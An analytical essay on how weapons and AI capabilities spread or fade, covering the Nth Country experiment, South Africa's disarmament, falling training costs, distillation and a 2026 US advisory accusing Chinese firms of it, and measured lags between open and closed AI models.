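### The Nth Country Experiment

People who think that written knowledge is enough often cite an experiment Livermore ran in the 1960s. Officials wanted to know how easily the next country, the "Nth", could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory asked a few capable physicists with no weapons experience to produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

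*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) says that David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began working half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. They could use any public source, but had to request computing and technical help in writing through a committee, so that people's reactions could not give them hints. They submitted a final design in September 1966 and the full draft of their report that December, after about two and a half years and three person-years of work. Laboratory staff "tested" the design hypothetically in April 1967, but nobody built anything.

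Whether the design would have worked is harder to establish, because censors have removed most of the technical evaluation. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design reported that their calculations disagreed with the team's, and they thought the team's confidence in the expected explosive power was unwarranted. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no evidence of success beyond Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior Livermore researcher had told the team the bomb would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". That remark could mean many things.

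The National Security Archive (2025) later published documents that make it more likely that the experiment succeeded. In a notice from the time, the State Department called the design workable, and the laboratory told officials in briefings that the experiment had succeeded. This is testimony rather than the actual calculations, but it is better evidence than one recollection.

Even a complete success would have answered only part of the question, because the rules told the team to assume that any material could be made into any shape. That assumption removed most of the work that had troubled the British and the Soviets. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes too far in concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. The three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the experiment's editor,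 James Frank, suggested when asked that not just any three physicists could have done it.

The experiment suggests that a few able people can learn a great deal about a weapon without meeting anyone who has built one. This is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's findings, because the experiment tested design on paper and their strongest historical evidence concerns manufacture. The team also had less help than a real programme would. Frank notes that its members had no larger group of colleagues to whom they could explain and defend their ideas, and he considered doing so a vital part of the process.

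### Knowing that something is possible

Dobson and his two fellow physicists believed they had one great advantage over the scientists at Los Alamos, because they already knew that a bomb could be built. That knowledge would survive even if all the designs and the people who made them were gone.

Knowing that a technology can be built helps others build it in two ways. It makes them more willing to begin, and it keeps them from giving up when early attempts fail, much as children keep trying to ride a bicycle because they have seen an older sibling do it. MacKenzie reports that the Soviet Union made only a modest research effort until 1945, when Stalin's government made the project a top priority in response to the American bombs. Fear of the West contributed to this change, along with the proof that a bomb could work. Britain's successful test in 1952 helped France in a similar way, because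 many people in France had thought only a superpower could build a bomb, and Britain was not one.

Later programmes usually knew more than the fact that an earlier one had succeeded. The Americans had disclosed that both uranium and plutonium worked, so the Soviet team could safely concentrate on plutonium first instead of developing both at full speed. A hint about which route works saves more work than news of success alone.

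The same difficulty arises in AI, where developers usually reveal more than the result itself. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company withheld the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it had more time to think. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had its own strong base model and had worked on related methods before OpenAI's announcement, so those four months do not show how long a developer would need to match o1 starting from the announcement alone.

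Biology provides another case. In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than its competitors in an international contest. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference but did not publish the full method until the following July. In the meantime, Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington used ideas from the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

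Both examples suggest that a skilled group can get most of the way to a result within months once it knows that the result is possible and roughly how someone reached it. Neither example separates the effects of these two kinds of knowledge. They also don't show what a less experienced group could do, because both teams were already among the best in their fields.

### Whether someone will want to rebuild

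The premise that someone will always want the technology back receives less attention, perhaps because it seems obvious. An opinion article from Common Dreams disputes it, arguing that people drop useless or outdated technologies without forgetting how they work. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, once proposed using such bombs to dig seaports, and other physicists spent years designing a rocket powered by nuclear explosions. Nobody is pursuing these ideas, although anyone can read about them.

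That is a good answer to the claim that a technology must return because people remember it, but a weaker one when the technology would give its owner an advantage over everyone else. In a disarmed world, a state with even a few bombs might hope to intimidate its neighbours, so the incentive to rebuild could grow as others disarmed. Even then, the technology would return only if the same people both wanted to rebuild it and were able to. A terrorist group that wants a bomb but cannot make one does not bring the technology back, and neither does a rich state that could make one but does not want to.

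Ritchie offers one explanation of how the wish for weapons and the means to make them fade together. In this account, a weapons programme depends on links between materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. Materials include warheads and factories, and competencies include the know-how described above. Meanings are what people take the weapons to be for, such as security or national prestige. Institutions are the organisations and routines that hold the other three together. Disarmament that is hard to reverse "unmakes" the programme by breaking these links and then letting the parts decay.

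Ritchie uses the term weak decline for cases where production stops but everything needed to resume it remains. In strong decline, the materials are gone, the skilled people have left, and rebuilding is very hard, though not impossible. A programme can also start to decline without any decision to end it. After the Cold War, senior American officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, military officers had less reason to specialise in them, and the laboratories began to lose expertise. Critics called this "erosion by design". The government eventually acted to stop the decline, which shows that the capability had depended on people working to maintain it.

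### What South Africa dismantled, and what it kept

South Africa is the clearest example of a state that built its own nuclear weapons and gave them up. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of six complete devices and an unfinished seventh in February 1990. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not reveal the former programme to parliament until March 1993, and international inspectors confirmed over the following months that South Africa had dismantled it.

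South Africa still has highly enriched uranium, under international safeguards. Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, finds that South African policymakers understand irreversibility narrowly, as taking this material out of military use and letting inspectors monitor it. They have not given up the uranium or the right to enrich more, and Pretorius thinks going further would require similar steps by states that still have nuclear weapons.

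South Africa has stayed disarmed for more than three decades, although it still has part of the means to rearm. In Ritchie's terms, it gave up the weapons and the programme's purpose but kept an important material. This suggests that a lasting reversal by one state depends heavily on what its government wants and whether outsiders can see what it is doing, and may not require the state to forget anything. South Africa's disarmament removed no other state's weapons, however, and its small programme, only about two decades old, was probably easier to undo than a great power's arsenal would be.

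Resistance to closing a programme grows with its size and age. Ritchie notes that large technical systems acquire defenders, and that people who would lose out if they closed tend to organise. Civilian and military work may also overlap, as in Britain's nuclear industry, so a government that wants to make rearmament very difficult may have to dismantle things it values for other reasons.

### Which parts of an AI capability could be lost

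A copy of a model's weights is a finished product, whereas the bomb diagrams that reached the Soviet Union described an object that thousands of people then had to learn to make. The weights do contain tacit knowledge in one sense, because nobody can write out most of what a large neural network does as instructions. But this knowledge is stored in a file that anyone can copy perfectly, so nobody has to learn it from an expert. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a capability to fade while a copy of the weights survives along with computers that can run it.

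Destroying every copy of a model's weights eliminates the capability only if nobody can train a replacement. That depends on whether anyone still has access to the training recipe and the chips.

Training methods can be partly written down, and a good description can be enough to reproduce a model. In February 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the largest version. By August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a model of the same size. GPT-2 was small by today's standards, and leading developers now train on a far larger scale and cannot repeat their largest runs often. Their researchers have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at full scale, and whether to continue a run that is going badly. Weapons designers rely on similar judgement, because in both fields full-scale trials are too expensive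 to settle every doubt.

If all frontier training stopped for a generation, some of that judgement would probably disappear. The halt would have to be long and nearly universal, because several companies in at least two countries now have the judgement, and researchers move between them. What remained would also be more useful to newcomers than the papers at Los Alamos, because surviving models could help them write the programs and interpret the experiments, and old weights would give them a working example to study.

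Making advanced chips is the part of AI development that most resembles making bombs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Engineers at these firms and their suppliers have spent decades learning to control processes with hundreds of steps, and a newcomer can't gain their skill by buying the same machines. TSMC itself brought experienced workers from Taiwan when it set up a factory in Arizona. According to Dennis, physics groups in the 1930s often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the published papers, so they likewise hired someone from the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it.

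If the most advanced chip factories closed and their staff dispersed, rebuilding them could take many years, even with complete documents. The loss would first limit the training of new models. Existing chips would keep working for years, and a model that needs only a few of them would be among the last things to disappear. The factories also supply the processors in phones and other computers. A government that closed them to unmake AI would face Britain's nuclear problem on a much larger scale, because the part that is hardest to rebuild is one that the rest of the economy uses every day.

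## How a capability passes from one developer to others

A developer trying to catch up with a rival may be able to get much of what it needs from that rival, with or without permission. Even if it gets nothing from the rival, better chips and training methods make existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce.

| Channel | What the follower gains | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Usually only the news that the capability is possible | Denying the follower chips, or an agreement not to build |
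| Falling cost | The same capability for less money | Very little, short of slowing chip-making and research everywhere |
| Published research | Methods, as far as people can write them down | Secrecy before publication |
| Published weights | A finished model | A decision not to publish, but nothing afterwards |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Some of that model's abilities | Checks on customers, hidden reasoning, or no outside access |
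| Theft | A finished model, or the secrets of making one | Better security |
| Movement of staff | Tacit knowledge, including what failed | Contracts and higher pay, up to a point |

Paying to use a closed model does not transfer its capability to the customer, because the customer can use the capability without possessing it and the developer can end the arrangement.

### Why a capability can spread while the leader stays ahead

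Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show how a capability can spread even if its developer gives nothing away. Their model begins with an investment i, the money a developer spends on compute for training. A function f_h turns the money into a number of arithmetic operations, b, and depends on the price and quality of chips. A second function, f_a, turns the operations into performance, p, and depends on the training methods:

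b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. A capability appears, sometimes quite suddenly, when performance passes a certain level.

Chips and methods both improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. If Fₜ(i) is the performance that an investment i buys in year t, then:

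Fₜ₊₁(i) > Fₜ(i)

The access effect follows from this. Suppose a capability requires performance p\*, and a developer must invest i\* to reach it in year t, so that Fₜ(i\*) = p\*. A year later, investing i\* achieves performance above p\*. Since performance rises with investment, a smaller sum is then enough to reach p\*, and developers who could not afford i\* may be able to afford the smaller sum.

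The leader benefits from the same improvements. If the leader always invests more than the follower, then Fₜ(leader's investment) is greater than Fₜ(follower's investment) in every year. By the time a company with a moderate budget, and later a private individual, reaches the capability, the leader has a better one. A leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely without keeping any particular capability to itself. This lead offers little protection if the capability is dangerous, since someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model good enough to do it.

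### A worked example

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, and a follower has $10 million. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it will be $1 billion ÷ rᵗ after t years. The follower can afford it once the cost has fallen a hundredfold, so rᵗ = 100 and:

t = ln 100 ÷ ln r

The follower reaches the capability after about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, or about 1.8 years if it falls thirteenfold a year. The table gives the wait for other budgets.

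| Follower's budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls thirteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 2.7 years |
| $100,000 | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Each tenfold cut in the follower's budget adds the same amount of time, so even a very large advantage in money gives the leader only a modest number of years. The calculation assumes that the follower learns of better methods as soon as the leader does. If the follower gets every improvement a year late, it reaches the capability a year later. It also needs time to hire people, obtain chips and carry out the training.

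Meanwhile, the leader will probably spend more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training frontier models is growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the leader in the example will spend $3.5 billion on next year's model. If costs fall threefold a year, the follower will match that model 5.3 years after it appears, compared with 4.2 years for the leader's first model. The follower eventually acquires every capability, but it falls further behind the leader.

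### Training costs and running costs

The example concerns the cost of training a model from scratch, so a realistic rate must be based on training costs. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, nearly a fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall of slightly more than threefold a year.

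Training costs may be falling faster now. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Chip performance per dollar also grows 1.49-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*. Multiplying the two rates implies that training costs fall about fifteenfold a year, with a range from threefold to seventy-fivefold. The follower with $10 million would then match the capability after about 1.7 years, with a range from 1.1 to 4.2.

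That range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests used to compare them. Many estimates also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, based on the models that reach each capability level with the least training compute. If that is right, a developer that spends a hundred times as much as its rivals gains a lead of only about a year.

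Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

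This thirteenfold figure is close to the fifteenfold estimate for training only by coincidence. We can't tell from the price of a question how much it cost to train Luna. Prices also depend on competition. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly achieved score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability.

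*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running models fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold to better algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this threefold figure with an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for training halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. The two figures are close, but neither confirms the other, because one is about running models and the other is about training them.

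The cost of training limits who can build a capability without help. Once someone has the capability, for example by downloading a published model, running costs limit only how much they can use it.

### When the lead shrinks or grows

A developer's lead shrinks when its model can barely improve or when further improvement stops being useful. Computers could already recognise handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a vast budget can do hardly any better than a student. In other cases, a better model would not improve the application. An app that responds to a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. Pilz and colleagues call these limits performance ceilings. Followers continue to narrow the gap once the leader reaches one, although the leader may keep its customers by building the model into products they already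 use.

Growing investment and private improvements in methods or chips have the opposite effect. The leader's advantage is greatest just after a new capability appears, because nobody else can reach it yet. In some fields, even a small lead is worth a lot. A trading firm that is slightly faster than the others may take most of the profit, and a lawyer only needs to beat the opposing side.

Better methods may favour the largest developers. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The transformer matched the LSTM's performance with about a sixth of the compute in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and with about a twenty-sixth in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements behave like this, developers with small budgets gain less from them than those with large ones, and a follower would wait longer than the worked example suggests. But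 the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training, so they are weak evidence about today's largest models. Better training data may explain more of the progress, and a follower can sometimes copy data or have another model produce it.

The developer that spends the most is not always the first to reach a capability. AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for specialised tools of this kind, which could help someone design a biological weapon.

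### Methods, people and weights

Followers once learned better methods mostly from publications. Google researchers, for example, described the transformer openly in 2017. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy slows followers down, but methods already published remain public, and a company that keeps its own methods secret can still read what others publish. American companies, for instance, can learn from the detailed reports that Chinese developers have published on their models.

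As companies published less, the movement of staff became more important. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through people changing jobs. A researcher who moves brings judgement about large training runs and knows which promising ideas failed, something companies seldom publish. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. A company can offer its staff more money or sue those who take documents, but it cannot stop them from remembering what they learned. California, where many leading companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

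A thief can take a model's weights or a developer's methods. Stolen weights provide one finished model, but a stolen method improves f_a in every model the thief trains afterwards. A method may also be harder to protect, because an employee may be able to remember it, while copying a large file of weights across a company's network leaves traces that a security team can look for. Thieves can also take information about the hardware and software that models run on. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres.

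When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can get them without stealing them and can build on them. According to one explanation relayed in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones because DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and the others close much of the remaining gap through post-training. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible because a company that starts from a published base model can spend its money on the later stages.

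### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Anthropic's statement that leading laboratories routinely distil their models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match all the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "car" a probability of 60 per cent and "truck" 30 per cent, the student learns that both words would fit, which the word "car" alone would not show. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance and needed 3 per cent as much compute to train, according to Epoch AI.

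The developers of DistilBERT had full access to the teacher, which was an open model. A company that wants to distil a rival's closed model usually sees only the text it produces. The company writes or collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher, and discards the poor answers. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, a stage that engineers call supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

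L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the answer so far. L gets smaller as the student's predictions get closer to the teacher's writing.

The answers are much more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning. In a mathematics problem, for example, the reasoning shows the student the steps that lead to the final answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation.

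Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's answers is only the start of post-training. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that developers then generate and filter more data and put the student through extensive reinforcement learning. A rival's model could grade the student's work at that stage, but Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive for that and would not help much. Researchers who publish their complete training recipes have often had better results with smaller teachers than with the strongest model.

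Distillation therefore transfers some of what the teacher can do, in the areas the prompts cover, to a student that is already capable enough to learn it. It does not transfer the weights or the training recipe. A developer can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, hiding the model's reasoning, or watching for unusual patterns of use. These measures can fail because a question asked to collect training data may look the same as any other. Keeping a model for internal use would completely prevent outsiders from distilling it, though researchers could still leave with what they knew, and thieves could still try to take the weights.

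### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies also claim that the companies hid their identity to get around access restrictions, and that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how they develop AI.

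The agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. Altering answers could harm customers whom a developer wrongly suspects.

American companies had made similar accusations before. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation later in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). These companies can see the traffic on their own systems, so they are well placed to know how much of it looks like distillation, but they also compete with the companies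 they accuse. Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed hard for the government's investigation, so the advisory may not be independent of their earlier claims.

None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, but The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies.

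Part of the American industry also objects to treating distillation as theft. In July, before the advisory, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. It urged policymakers not to confuse an essential research technique with the unauthorised taking of data, and to use narrow legal and commercial rules against the latter. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and Meta publishes some of its models, so these companies have interests in the matter too. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

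### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but not how much the data improved its models. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model with and without the data and compare the results, which the companies could do but outsiders cannot.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later, in August and September 2025. Most of the others also appeared after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later updates. These discrepancies make the advisory poor evidence about which data went into which model, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

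The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only about five weeks earlier, on June 9. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot might have had time for a late round of fine-tuning, but that could hardly account for most of what K3 can do.

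DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million. The agencies call this misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but ten billion tokens of that data would have cost only $150,000 at $15 per million, the list price for Claude Sonnet's output in 2025. The $5.6 million also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, as the company acknowledged when it published the number. If DeepSeek did rely on American models, the more important omission is what American companies spent to develop them.

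There are still good reasons to think distillation helped. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's answers. The volume is also large enough to matter. Anthropic counted around 16 million exchanges across the three companies it accused, and Lambert puts a typical dataset for supervised fine-tuning at around a million prompts. Chinese developers also have a strong motive to distill, because they have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

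A shortage of compute also gives developers a reason to use it more efficiently. In an ordinary transformer, the attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples attention's work. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke credits Chinese laboratories with methods that cut this work by about a factor of ten by concentrating on the most relevant tokens. These methods probably did not come from distillation, because Claude's answers to ordinary questions do not reveal how to build a more efficient network. They are probably the best evidence that Chinese laboratories' progress depends on substantial research of their own.

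*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models give a student model a very good start in learning to reason, but that Chinese progress would not slow much without them. Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability, though it still helps followers entering fields where they are far behind, such as research-level physics. The agencies and their critics could therefore both be partly right, because distillation may save a company a great deal of work at one stage of training, most of all in its weakest subjects, without being the core of its development.

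Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if American companies managed to stop distillation altogether, the labs that rely on it would be set back temporarily, and independent labs would suffer more than large technology companies, which have their own data. Published models would also remain available as teacher models.

Blocking distillation delays a follower less when training costs are falling quickly for other reasons. Suppose distillation would halve the follower's training costs. Blocking it would then delay the follower by about 0.6 years if costs fall threefold a year, or 0.3 years if they fall thirteenfold. If distillation would cut costs tenfold, the delays would be about 2.1 and 0.9 years. But some of the measured fall in training costs may come from distillation. If so, blocking it would also slow that fall, and the delay would be longer than these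 figures suggest.

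## How long the first developer stays ahead

Blocking one channel of diffusion may delay a follower by some months, and how much that matters depends on how long the leader would stay ahead without the block. In estimates from 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best closed ones. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on different definitions of the lag, different tests, and different pairs of leader and follower.

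### What a lag measures

A lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of ability and a later model, of some stated kind, that reaches it. If T(s) is the date on which a group of developers first reached level s, the lag at that level is:

L(s) = T_follower(s) − T_leader(s)

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's open model R1 matched several of its scores on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. That is how long open models took to reach those scores, and also how long closed models had already been able to do what R1 could do when it came out.

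Nobody knows when an open model will match today's best closed one, so the current lag can only be measured by looking back. "Four months behind" means that today's best open model performs about as well as the best closed models did four months ago. It doesn't predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones, which could be more than four months if their developers lose access to chips.

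Developers release models at intervals, so even a backward-looking lag can be ambiguous. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. K2.6's lag behind closed models can therefore be correctly given as more than eight months, measured at GPT-5's score, or as five months, measured at K2.6's own score. The lag also grows by a day every day between releases and drops when the follower's next model comes out, so an estimate made just after a big release by the follower makes it look closer than it usually is.

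*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a more extreme case. Moonshot released Kimi K3 seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Taken at face value, K3's test results suggested that it had caught up, with a lag of one week or seven, depending on the model chosen for comparison. However, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy organisation SCSP, puts K3 behind Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, at 158 to 163.

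The measured lead also depends on which developers are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. That average is about twice its early estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones, partly because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open models in those years. Its Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024. Since then, the leading open models have mostly been Chinese, so the two comparisons now give similar results.

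Many people have no data centre and can't afford to rent one, so they can run only models small enough for a home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models matched the frontier within a year.

All these comparisons use released models. If a leader holds a model back for three months while a follower publishes after two weeks, the follower's real lag is about two and a half months longer than the release dates suggest. Anthropic's charts of its internal models show that companies hold back stronger models, but companies rarely say when they finished training one, so outsiders can't reliably correct for the delay.

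### The main measurements

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long open models took, on average, to match the best score that any model had reached on its index. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as around three, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not statistically significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, though it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

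Epoch AI next estimated that the best open model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the test results many times and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as level with the leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

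That rule favors the follower, because noisier scores make it easier for a model to count as having caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, since the two estimates used different methods and four months lies within the earlier estimate's confidence interval.

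Two estimates concern cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on a cyber version of its index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open model. Lags of this length also occur outside hacking, as Epoch AI had also found one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

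The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated a shorter lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Researchers can also measure the lag separately on each test, as the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 50 per cent, to when an open model does. In 2026 this method gave about 110 usable lags across 17 tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones.

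| Source and date | Follower and leader | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed | General index, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American | General index | 7 |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor, August 2026 | Open and closed | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 |
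| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed | Artificial Analysis scores | 3 |
| Test-by-test comparison, 2026 | Open and closed | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Test-by-test comparison, 2026 | Open and closed | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 |

### Why private tests show a larger gap

When a test's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer them correctly without being able to solve similar problems. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test rises. Neither is easy if the examiners keep the questions secret. Closed developers can game public tests too, so the larger gap between open and closed models on private tests suggests that open developers do it more or gain more from it. This may be because a smaller company needs good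 published scores to attract attention, while a large one learns more from its paying customers about where its models fail.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the private tests work. Examiners who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese developer's model through another company that promises not to keep the data, rather than through the developer's own service. If that company has set the model up badly, the score will be too low. Some developers of closed models have also had an advantage on supposedly private tests. OpenAI, for example, has had access to problems from the mathematics test FrontierMath, which could make closed models appear to reach a score earlier than they really did. The private set also contains all the tests of general reasoning, where open models may simply be weaker.

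For these reasons, the private figure of 8 to 10 months may somewhat overstate the lag on tests. It could still understate the lag on everyday work, because developers of every kind prepare their models for tasks that resemble tests, and a customer's new problem is not in anyone's training data. Nobody has measured that lag well enough to know.

Which estimate to plan with depends on the decision. A software company deciding how quickly to repair its products should use the shorter estimates, because if they prove too short, it will only have hurried unnecessarily. A government that relies on keeping its lead also has reason to assume that the lead is short.

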